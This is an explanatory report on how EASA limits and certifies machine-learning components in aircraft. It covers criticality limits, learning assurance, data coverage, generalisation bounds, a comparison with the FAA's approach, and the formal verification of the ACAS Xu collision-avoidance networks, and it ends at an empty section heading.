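EASA's concept papers include a camera-based landing guidance system among their use cases. A simplified system of this kind shows how the limit works. In this example, a network finds the runway in a camera image and calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway. The developers trained it on labelled images and then froze its weights. The table lists four uses of the same network. The failure conditions are assumed for illustration, since a real hazard assessment would depend on the aircraft and its other equipment.

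| Use of the network | AI Level | Worst failure condition | DAL | Position under Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting recorded video after the flight | 0 | No safety effect | E | Limit does not apply |
| Display for the pilot in clear weather, alongside a conventional landing aid | 1A | Major | C | Open |
| Only source of guidance for a pilot descending through cloud | 1A | Catastrophic | A | Excluded |
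| Steering the autopilot to touchdown in cloud, with the pilot watching | 2A | Catastrophic | A | Excluded |

In clear weather, the pilot can look out the window and compare the display with the other landing aid. A wrong position adds to the workload and reduces the safety margin, but the crew has good ways to catch it. EASA would consider an application for this use.

Suppose the operator wants pilots to follow the same display down through cloud, with no other guidance. The pilot still makes every decision and moves the controls, so the network gains no authority and the AI Level is still 1A. But the pilot has nothing to check the display against, and a wrong but plausible position could lead them to fly into the ground. The assurance level therefore rises from C to A, and the application falls outside what EASA will accept.

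If the designers connect the network to the autopilot, its authority increases too. This is a Level 2A system because the pilot watches and can disconnect it. But an aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute covers the last 100 feet in less than nine seconds, and in that time the pilot would have to notice the error, decide that the display is wrong and start to climb. The failure condition therefore remains catastrophic even though the pilot can override the system. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

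As an invented example, suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 100,000 approaches. In clear weather, a pilot who catches 99 out of every 100 of these errors leaves one bad approach in ten million. In cloud, the pilot catches none, so bad approaches are a hundred times as common, at one in 100,000, even though the network's error rate is the same.

EASA limits the roles a network can fill but sets no maximum for its size, accuracy or skill. A version of the network with half as many errors would still need level A in cloud, and its developers would still have no accepted way to show that it met level A. EASA allows even a very capable network in a role where its errors cannot do much harm.

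EASA's limits depend mainly on a component's role, but also on how it was trained. At level C, the clear-weather display may use a network trained on labelled images, but not one trained without labels. This again reflects the state of the evidence, since methods for checking unsupervised learning are less developed.

EASA reasons similarly about AI tools that approved organisations use. In its 2026 conference paper, it proposed that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk. The same tool could therefore need qualification in one use but not in another.

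### From concept papers to proposed rules

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) traces the agency's work on AI to an internal task force set up in October 2018. The agency published its first roadmap in February 2020 and the concept papers after that.

| Document | Date | AI Levels | Scope | Criticality limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 01 | December 2021 | 1 | Supervised learning | EASA "anticipates a limitation" at IDAL A and B |
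| Issue 02 | March 2024 | 1 and 2 | Supervised learning, with first objectives for unsupervised | A and B excluded; only D open to unsupervised learning |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | 1 and 2 | General requirements for trustworthy AI | EASA's summary does not mention one |
| Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | EASA's announcement does not mention one |

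Between Issue 01 and Issue 02, EASA extended its guidance from systems that assist people to systems that can act under human oversight. It still excluded the same criticality levels, but it worded the limit more firmly, changing it from something EASA anticipated in 2021 to a statement by 2024 of what it would accept.

A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA publishes for comment before it changes its regulatory material. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, designed to apply first to the areas of aviation named in the EU's AI Act and later to others. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments when AVweb's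 article appeared.

The general framework has to be adapted to the rules for particular activities, such as designing aircraft or running an airport. EASA planned a second NPA for this purpose in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the whole effort, lists 14 numbered EU regulations for amendment, as well as the rules for air taxis, aerodrome equipment and ground handling.

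EASA's summary leaves open whether the NPA keeps the criticality limit. The terms of reference make Issue 02 the basis of the rulemaking, which is a reason to expect some form of the limit to remain. But EASA calls the restriction initial, so it might fit better in guidance, which the agency can revise more easily. Its absence from the specifications would not by itself show that EASA had become willing to approve a level A network.

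### What Proposed Issue 03 could change

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, asked for comments by 12 August, and described it as the last concept paper under the current roadmap (EASA, 2026). Its Level 3 material covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

The expansion to Level 3 does not by itself change how critical a learned component may be. A system can have full authority over a function whose failure does little harm, such as cabin lighting. EASA could therefore publish guidance for Level 3 and keep excluding levels A and B. Unsupervised AI could then enter service in minor functions, but a system that flew passengers without a pilot still could not use learned components at the critical levels.

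mefby gives more detail about the draft, although a blogger's reading of its opening chapters carries less weight than EASA's own text. According to this account, systems still receive assurance levels according to the harm that a failure could cause, and the amount of scrutiny still rises with the level. The main novelty is a credit for "net safety benefit". An AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could earn a reduction of one assurance level. The credit would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, it could not take a system below a set floor, and a special EASA board would rule on each case.

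Such a credit would relax Issue 02's rule against reducing levels, and it could let some applications past the limit even if EASA kept the limit unchanged. For example, Issue 02 excludes a detector that warns pilots of other aircraft if its worst failure condition calls for level B. With a reduction of one level, the same detector would need only level C, which is open to supervised learning. Whether this would work depends on how EASA combines the credit with the exclusion, which mefby's account does not cover.

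The argument for the credit is that conventional certification assesses the effects of a system's failure but gives no weight to the accidents the system prevents. If pilots often miss small aircraft and a detector finds most of them, keeping the detector out of the cockpit leads to avoidable deaths. EASA acknowledged in its 2026 conference paper that some AI applications reduce existing risks in ways that conventional methods cannot.

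The credit reduces the evidence required about a component because of a benefit that itself needs evidence. An average improvement can hide a new kind of rare accident. A detector might find nine aircraft that pilots would have missed, then show another in the wrong place and lead the crew to turn towards it. The common detections are easy to count in a trial, but the rare error may not occur until years later. Excluding the most catastrophic conditions deals with the worst part of this problem. For the rest, much would depend on how strictly the board interpreted "demonstrably".

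mefby also reports that the draft confines itself to AI for specific jobs in defined contexts. Artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do almost any task, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". At first sight this is a limit on capability after all. But the whole process of certification starts from a list of functions and what happens when each one fails, and engineers cannot write that list for a system that has no particular function. The draft does admit large language models, the technology behind chatbots, subject to strict limits on criticality and a careful evaluation of their performance. On this account, EASA would consider a general-purpose model if the applicant gave it a particular job.

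### What is binding today

European aircraft designs must comply with the EU's Basic Regulation on aviation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, and its implementing rules. The concept papers are not law. EASA writes in Issue 02 that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. The NPA is a proposal, and Issue 03 is a draft of another concept paper.

The guidance becomes binding when EASA applies it to an individual project through special conditions, as it was already doing by 2023, according to its roadmap from that year. A special condition is part of the design's certification basis, so the applicant has to meet it.

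An applicant could therefore legally ask EASA to consider a level B network. The applicant would have to invent a means of compliance for objectives where EASA says none is available, and then persuade EASA to consider an application it has said it will not accept. The limit works because an aircraft needs EASA's approval before it can enter service, and EASA can withhold approval without proving that a network is dangerous.

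The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation on aviation so that the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems into account when it adopts future rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. EASA's 2023 roadmap explains this mechanism, which was Article 81 in the draft Act. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first proposal for taking those requirements into account.

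The Act's requirements include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. In the November 2025 slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller matches these requirements to EASA's objectives for the ethical assessment of AI. "High-risk" in the Act is a legal category that does not correspond to any assurance level. EASA based the exclusion of levels A and B on its judgement about methods, which it published in 2021, almost three years before the Act took effect.

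In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay probably makes little difference to a company seeking approval for a learned component now, because Article 108 operates through aviation rules that EASA is still writing. In the meantime, the company faces the same special conditions as before. The delay may give EASA more time for the second NPA. Waller's slides show the present phase of rulemaking and guidance running until 2027.

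### The FAA's approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA sets general objectives and then applies them to projects, while the FAA works through projects and expects wider standards to follow. By their account, the roadmap sets out seven guiding principles but does not list any excluded assurance levels.

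Under these principles, the FAA still intends to start cautiously, with narrow functions of low criticality such as level D advice to pilots, and to expand as confidence grows. It sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo operations as places to gain experience at lower risk. Applicants should use existing safety methods unless these are clearly inadequate, and industry committees should develop the new ones. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility for what a system does has to stay with its designers and developers.

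The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt while it operates. The FAA will at first approve only learned systems, and EASA made the same choice in Issue 01.

The distinction matters because an authority approves a particular design. If the weights change after every flight, the network on the aircraft is no longer the one engineers tested before approval. Two aircraft of the same type could leave the factory with identical networks and have different ones a month later. If one then made a dangerous error, investigators could not infer whether the other would make it too.

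EASA has added reinforcement learning to its guidance in Proposed Issue 03, but this does not permit an aircraft to keep learning in flight. Reinforcement learning is a way to train a model. Developers can let a system practise in a simulator for the equivalent of many years, freeze the result and install it as a learned system. People sometimes confuse reinforcement learning with learning systems, which keep learning in operation.

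The FAA and EASA reach similar results for a level D advisory network. The FAA has accepted a means of compliance for one, and EASA's limit permits level D. At level C, an applicant in Europe can work from published objectives, while an applicant in the United States has to negotiate more of the method with the FAA. EASA does not currently accept learned components above level C.

A shared standard would bring the two agencies closer. The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard on machine learning is planned for the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The 2025 draft limits the first issue to supervised models that do not adapt in service and, for aircraft, to level C and below. The standard could give applicants on both sides of the Atlantic an agreed method for the levels that EASA already accepts, but it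 would leave levels A and B without one.

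## The evidence asked for a learned component

A company that wants to install a learned component at level C or below still has to show that the component works. EASA's method is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to components whose behaviour comes from training data. EASA asks for the same kind of planned, systematic work, aimed at errors in the learning process. The finished component also has to reach a specified performance, generalise to unseen data, and stay robust in poor conditions.

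The process came out of two joint studies, both titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing guidance system as its test case. EASA called its report a first major step in defining learning assurance. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and tested a camera system that detects other aircraft. *CoDANN II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the current edition of the second report, states that the two projects together investigated every step of the process. Daedalean was bringing such systems to market at the time, so it had a commercial interest in a process that applicants could complete.

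Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The first CoDANN study replaced this with a W, which is two Vs in a row. In the first V, developers work down from requirements through data to training, then up to verifying the trained model. In the second, they install the model on the aircraft's computer and verify the installed version. The second V is necessary because the installed model is a converted copy of the trained one.

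### Requirements and the operational design domain

The applicant first describes who will use the system, for what tasks and under what conditions, including those in which it works badly. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain. The operational design domain (ODD) sets out the conditions for the learned component alone, in finer detail. For a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft, the operational domain might be daytime flight in good visibility. The ODD would add the brightness and contrast of the image, the blur from vibration, and how many pixels the other aircraft fills.

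Each parameter in the operational design domain (ODD) has a range, and one range can depend on another, as the height of the sun depends on the time of day. The ODD can be narrower than the operational domain if the model performs well only in part of it, and the rest of the system must then handle the part the model doesn't cover. The ODD is occasionally wider, because EASA allows developers to extend a range when this improves the model.

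The applicant also writes requirements for the data, covering its accuracy, its origin, how people label it and how developers protect it from corruption. Specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning then review the ODD for errors and omissions. Developers must pass any requirements they add later to the engineers who do the safety assessment.

An applicant fails this step if the ODD leaves out a condition that changes the output. Such an omission is hard to catch later because nearly all the remaining coverage checks are made against the ODD. For example, if the ODD doesn't list insects on the lens, nobody will count the images that show them.

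EASA expects industry standards to supply the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) but prescribes no method for finding them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, proposes one. It sorts operating conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects, and lists the permitted range for each in a table. The test case was pyCASX, a collision avoidance system in which neural networks compress very large tables of precalculated advice. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use, which makes omissions easier to spot but doesn't prove that the ODD is complete.

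The term "operational design domain" can mislead readers who know it from self-driving cars. Car makers use it for the conditions in which the whole vehicle is designed to operate, which EASA would call the operational domain.

### Data management

Developers collect data to match the ODD, then label and clean the data and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between candidate models, and they keep the test set back for verification. The applicant has to show that the data are accurate and traceable to their source, that the test set is independent of the other two, and that all three sets are complete and representative.

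Completeness means that the data cover every part of the ODD. EASA describes one way to check this, which is to divide the ODD into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and count the examples in each box. Ten parameters with five ranges each produce 9,765,625 boxes. The runway network described earlier was trained on 179,327 images, which would leave at least 98% of those boxes empty. For the later check of the model's performance across the ODD, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of parameters. This reduces the number of combinations to a manageable 1,125, but testing pairs can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a low sun, haze and a white aircraft.

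Representativeness means that the data occur in the right proportions. For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, standard statistical tests can compare the data with the expected distribution. Images are harder, since nobody can list all the possible backgrounds. The first CoDANN study suggested a discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended conditions. It has to give data sets from those conditions a high probability and all others a low one. The discriminator needs no labels, so it is easy to check, but in practice it may be another trained model.

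Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one approach in a thousand takes place in snow, a representative set of 50,000 images has about 50 with snow, which is probably too few to learn from. Adding 5,000 more snow images makes the set more complete, but the average error over the whole set is no longer an estimate of the average error in service. Developers who know how common each condition is can correct for this by measuring the error in each condition and weighting the results accordingly.

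EASA set up the MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) research project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme to fill gaps of this kind. According to EASA, the project concluded that developers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a great deal of expert work. One method compresses the data into two or three dimensions and plots them, so that an expert can look for clumps and empty areas. Another measures how complex the samples are, to look for complex regions with too few examples. A third compares the training and test sets sample by sample. All three can reveal gaps in the data, but a plot without gaps is weak evidence of completeness because the compression may have hidden them.

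Easily recognised failures at this step include an image that appears in both the training and test sets, a bird labelled as an aircraft, and a data-cleaning process that nobody can reproduce. EASA prefers real data for the test set, with synthetic data where real flights would be dangerous or impossible. It might tolerate some overlap between the training and test sets for low-criticality applications.

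### Training

Before training starts, the applicant fixes the model type, the learning algorithm, the error measure and the performance the model must reach. The applicant also sets limits on bias and variance. Bias here is the systematic error of a model that is too simple for its task. Variance is how much the result changes when developers train on a different sample of the same kind of data, and it tends to be high when a model is complex and data are scarce.

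Training has to be reproducible, so developers repeat it with small changes to the data or different random starting weights and compare the results. Suppose 19 of 20 runs produce mediocre detectors and one produces an excellent detector. The excellent one may still pass its tests, but the applicant would have trouble showing that the training process works, because a good process should not depend on a lucky run. The model also fails if it misses its target on the validation set or can keep learning in service.

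Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. If they retrain it for a new task, EASA applies all the learning objectives to the result. If they use it unchanged, they can rely on the supplier's documentation for some objectives, but they must produce the evidence themselves where that documentation is insufficient. A supplier that keeps its training data secret could therefore make its model unusable for the applicant. EASA also wants the applicant to identify and deactivate any functions of a third-party model that the aircraft does not need. This is a normal request for conventional software, but it is less clear how anyone would do it in a neural network whose weights all contribute to every function.

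### How well the model will perform on new data

A trained model nearly always does better on the data its developers had than on new data. The difference is the generalisation gap,

G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the error on the training data and E_out is the expected error in operation. Nobody can measure E_out directly before the aircraft flies. Objective LM-04 in EASA's guidance therefore asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which take the form

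P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant will accept, and δ is the chance that the real gap is larger because the data were unlucky. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the applicant claims that the error rate in operation will be within one percentage point of the measured one, and that at most one in a thousand developers using the same procedure would be wrong to claim this.

One way to get a bound is from the complexity of the model. EASA gives this example, which goes back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971:

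G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the family of models is. It is the largest number of examples that models in the family could label in every possible way. More data or a less flexible family tightens the bound.

A classifier as small as the runway network would have about 2,300 weights. If d equals the number of weights, which probably understates d for a network with several layers, then with 179,327 training images and δ = 0.001 the formula allows a gap of 25 percentage points. Reducing the gap to one point would require about 290 million images, or about 124 billion for a network with a million weights.

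The first CoDANN study also concluded that, for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. They are loose because they have to hold for every possible distribution of data and for every model in the family, including large networks that simply memorise the training set. The networks that developers actually obtain often generalise much better than the bound suggests, but this method can't show that they do. EASA leaves room for tighter bounds in future, for example through compressing the model.

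In the meantime, EASA points applicants to bounds that come from testing. If the model is fixed and the test samples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the error rate measured on n samples differs from the true one by ε or more:

P(difference ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

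For δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the tester needs about 38,000 samples. For ε = 0.0001, the tester needs about 380 million, because each additional decimal place in ε multiplies the number of samples by a hundred. The formula does not include the model's size, so 38,000 samples are enough whether the model has 2,300 weights or a billion.

The formula is pessimistic for models that make very few errors. If a detector gets every test image right, about 69,000 independent images are enough to show, at the same level of confidence, that its error rate is below one in 10,000. The calculation of failure-free test hours for conventional software uses the same reasoning. But detectors rarely get every real image right, and the result also depends on three conditions that are hard to meet.

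Developers must finalize the model before testing it. If they keep adjusting it in response to test results and retesting it on the same images, they gradually fit it to the test set. They can correct for comparing a hundred finished models by replacing 2/δ with 200/δ, which raises the requirement only from 38,000 samples to 61,000. An open-ended cycle of testing and adjustment has no such simple correction. Cima and colleagues therefore say that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test set, and EASA warns that going back to an earlier step may mean collecting a new test set.

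The samples must also be independent, which frames of a video are not. Suppose a camera records 127 encounters with other aircraft for ten seconds each, at 30 frames a second. The resulting 38,100 frames would be enough for a tolerance of one percentage point if they were independent. But if haze hides the other aircraft in one frame, it almost certainly hides it in the next. In the worst case, the detector gets all 300 frames of an encounter right or all of them wrong, so the tester effectively has 127 samples and a tolerance of 17 percentage points. Even separate encounters may not be fully independent if they all took place on the same afternoon with the same camera.

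The last condition is that the test samples come from the same distribution as the data the component receives in service. The runway network trained on morning images had a far larger error at night, which a test on 38,000 morning images would not have revealed, however accurately it measured the morning error. Even within the sampled domain, the bound applies only to the average error. If one image in a thousand shows snow, about 38 of the 38,000 will, and a detector could fail on all of them while its overall error rate rose by only a tenth of a percentage point. To claim the same tolerance for snow, the tester needs 38,000 images of snow.

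### From error rates to the safety assessment

EASA asks for something close to a failure rate for a learned component, which engineers do not assign to conventional software. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, the performance figures should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each way the component can fail. The applicant takes the measured error, adds a margin for the generalisation gap, and works out what the result means for the aircraft. If the margin makes the figure too high, the developers have to constrain the training further or change the system's design.

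Converting an error rate per frame into a failure rate per hour is not simple. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector that is wrong once in 10,000 frames is wrong 3.6 times an hour. The target for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per hour. A single wrong frame should not cause a failure condition, so conventional software usually combines many frames before it alerts the pilot. This removes isolated errors very effectively, but it does little when haze hides an aircraft for ten seconds, because the errors in those frames are not independent. The same dependence makes the test statistics less reliable.

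EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is hard and needs more study. It also reminds applicants that these bounds apply to average errors. Safety engineers need to know where errors cluster, so EASA recommends that developers study the inputs with the largest errors and restrict or protect the system on those inputs.

### Verifying the trained model

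The applicant then runs the trained model on the test set and checks the results against the requirements and the bound promised under LM-04. The model fails if its performance falls short of the requirements or if the gap exceeds that bound.

Besides good average performance, the applicant must show that the model is stable across the whole ODD, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise don't change its output much. Robustness tests also cover fog and snow, combinations of extreme values, inputs outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause a large error. EASA warns that no protection against such attacks has proved effective in all cases, and that a learned component's defences may lose effectiveness faster than those of other aviation technology.

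Mathematical proof could in principle replace some of this testing. A proof can establish, for instance, that no change below a certain size to a given image will alter the network's answer. EASA considers such methods promising but says they currently seem limited to local evaluations. A developer could complete such a proof for each of the 26,396 images in the runway network's test set and still have no guarantee about an image that resembles none of them.

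### Installing the model on the aircraft

Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it for the smaller computer on the aircraft. They remove the parts needed only for training, translate the model into another format, and often change how the computer stores and multiplies the numbers. The applicant has to list each change and show that the model behaves as before, within tolerances set in advance. Developers must make any changes that affect behaviour, such as deleting some of the weights or rounding them heavily, during the training phase, and verify the changed model in that phase.

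After the conversion, the applicant repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the installed model. Rounding might lower a detector's confidence in a distant aircraft from 51% to 49%, just below the 50% the system needs to report it, so the pilot gets no warning. If this happens more often than the tolerances allow, the installed model fails even though the trained one passed.

The software that runs the model follows the usual rules, but the hardware can be a problem. Neural networks often run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations in parallel. These calculations compete for memory in ways that are hard to predict, and EASA says that the existing hardware guidance does not account for this. The second CoDANN study examined whether GPUs could meet EASA's guidance for complex electronics and for processors with several cores. The first public report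 omitted this analysis for confidentiality reasons, but Daedalean released it in January 2024, according to EASA's web page on the study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*.

### Verifying the integrated component

The next tests cover the whole component, including the conventional software before and after the model. EASA expects at least two test environments. The first runs the component on the same type of computer the aircraft uses. The second also gives it realistic connections to the surrounding equipment, including its sensors. A detector can pass in the first and fail in the second if the real camera's images are darker than the recorded ones.

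The applicant then does what EASA calls "verification of verification", going back over the data and the training to confirm that the ODD was right, that the test data covered it, that every requirement has a test and that someone has explained every discrepancy. For conventional software, structural coverage provides part of this assurance by exposing code that no test has run. For a learned component, the applicant measures coverage of the ODD instead. This seems the best substitute available, but it is weaker because it cannot reveal a condition that the ODD omits.

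### Monitoring in service

The evidence so far holds only while the aircraft operates in the conditions its designers assumed. EASA therefore wants the system to check during operation whether its inputs lie inside the ODD, whether its outputs stay within the expected performance, and whether its confidence is high enough. Checking inputs is easy for a few numbers, such as speed and altitude, but much harder for images, which need techniques like the discriminator from the first CoDANN study. Cima and colleagues call checking inputs an essential prerequisite for any guarantee of performance on new data.

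Over the longer term, the applicant collects data from daily operations to check whether the inputs are drifting. A traffic detector trained before small drones became common might slowly get worse without any change to its weights. The applicant has to choose the measures, thresholds and evaluation periods before approval, so that there is an agreed point at which drift becomes a reason to act. EASA also asks for enough recorded data to reconstruct what the system did before an accident, stored in crash-survivable memory if the system is airborne.

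### When the model stays partly opaque

An applicant can complete all these steps without understanding how the model reaches its answers. EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not make complex models transparent enough, and adds explainability objectives that vary with who needs the explanation.

Pilots need a short, timely explanation that helps them decide whether to trust an output. Developers, certification staff and accident investigators need much more detail to find hidden bias or unintended behaviour. For them, EASA lists methods such as images of the patterns that parts of a network respond to most strongly, and maps of the pixels that most influenced an output. If a map shows that a detector reacted to the horizon instead of the aircraft above it, the developers have found a fault that test scores may have hidden. A map that highlights the aircraft is less informative,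 because it doesn't show that the detector will rely on the aircraft next time. EASA presents these methods as examples and describes the field as an area of current research.

EASA also wants the system to report a confidence level with its output. This helps only if the confidence level is accurate, which the applicant has to check with data. For example, of all the aircraft detections reported at 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be real aircraft.

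If the evidence on learning and explainability is still incomplete, the applicant must decide whether the remaining risk needs another layer of protection. This might be a monitor that switches to a conventional backup, or a way for the pilot to turn off a distracting function. The higher the AI Level and the criticality, the more likely EASA is to expect such a layer. It can compensate for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or the ethical assessment. An applicant whose system has a backup still needs the hazard analysis to determine whether the backup is good enough. EASA also mentions the more distant possibility of licensing AI systems somewhat as authorities license people.

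### The industry standard

EASA's guidance gives objectives and only sketches the means of meeting them. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard that will provide a detailed process, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. As in EASA's scheme, the objectives that apply depend on the effect a failure would have.

The committee has not yet published the standard. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE, which then aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments from August to mid-September 2025. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked use cases and other supporting material are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to use the standard without them. The standard does not cover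 information security or human factors, and the committee is preparing separate reports on both.

### What is missing at levels A and B

The draft standard and EASA's own limit both stop at level C. EASA does not name the objectives that lack a means of compliance at levels A and B when it sets out this limit, but its comments on individual objectives suggest the likely ones.

| Objective | What the applicant must show | What is still missing |
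|---|---|---|
| LM-04 and LM-14 | A bound on the generalisation gap, confirmed by testing | Bounds tight enough for large networks without enormous data sets |
| DM-07 | Complete and representative data | A general method that does not depend on expert judgement in each case |
| LM-13 | Robustness in adverse conditions | Proofs that cover more than the surroundings of single inputs |
| SA-01 | A conservative probability for each way of failing | An accepted link between a model's error rate and the safety analysis |
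| EXP-03 | Methods that explain the model or its outputs | Mature methods, since most are still research |
| IMP-05 | Assured hardware and software for the installed model | Guidance for graphics processors |

Unsupervised learning is the only case where EASA explicitly names an objective, LM-04, as a reason for its limit. The other entries are inferences from EASA's remarks. Most of these gaps also affect level C, but they matter less there because an applicant can make up for some of them by measuring how the component behaves, which is impractical at level B.

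Some of the gaps are also likely to last longer than others. EASA could write guidance for graphics processors once it has enough experience with them, and an applicant can avoid the problem by choosing simpler hardware. Proving that a large vision network behaves correctly throughout its ODD would require new mathematics and a precise definition of what an aircraft looks like in an image, which nobody has been able to write.

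## Designs that keep a learned component within what can be shown

Engineers can use a network on an aircraft without proving that it behaves correctly throughout its operational design domain, if they design the system so that safety doesn't depend on the network always being correct. They can give the network a job narrow enough that they can prove some of its important properties. They can pair it with a conventional monitor and a backup, an arrangement known as runtime assurance. Or they can have it advise a pilot who can check the advice another way.

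### ACAS Xu: 45 small networks and a solver

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, the system advises whether to turn and which way. Its developers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

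The advice depends on seven quantities. The previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of 45 networks to use. The other five quantities are the network's inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network scores "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

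Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network's inputs vary continuously, so there are always untested encounters between the tested ones. A proof can cover all of them at once because of how the units work. Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Take a network with two such units,

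y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

and suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 3. The first unit always passes on x. If x is below 1, the second unit gives zero, so y = x, which is less than 1. If x is 1 or more, the second unit gives x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Two cases cover infinitely many inputs.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that violates the property. It starts from values that may break the rules of some units, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the same unit has needed repair five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

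Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The table simplifies them.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties, for an approaching and a slower departing intruder) | 42 | Proved for all |
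| Four properties about the right advice in particular regions | 1 each | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The first property alone took about four and a half days of computing. The 35 failures of the second property came from a fault in the property itself. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. The failure in the last row was a real error. The network disagreed with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to correct this by retraining.

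### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. For an intruder approaching from straight ahead, the proved property applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. At a combined closing speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, two aircraft at the same altitude would collide in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The property also rules out only "clear of conflict", so a network that always turned the wrong way would satisfy it.

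The matching property for a departing intruder applies only if the two headings are exactly the same, so the proof does not cover headings that differ by even a tenth of a degree. These ten properties were a reasonable test of a new solver, but together they are not a specification of safe flight.

Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the advice avoids collisions, which also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. They left that question to future work. Their solver also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They limited the rounding error but could not rule out that it had affected a result, so the proofs are not fully guaranteed.

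ACAS Xu is also an unusually easy case, because its lookup table already contains the right answer for a great many encounters, while developers of a camera system have no such table. Even for ACAS Xu, the networks lose some of the table's information, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* describes a hybrid design called Safety Net that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. Developers of a hybrid could, for example, compare the networks with every entry in the table before installation and store the right answer wherever they differ. The hybrid's safety would then depend more on the comparison and the stored exceptions than on the training.

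### Network verification in 2026

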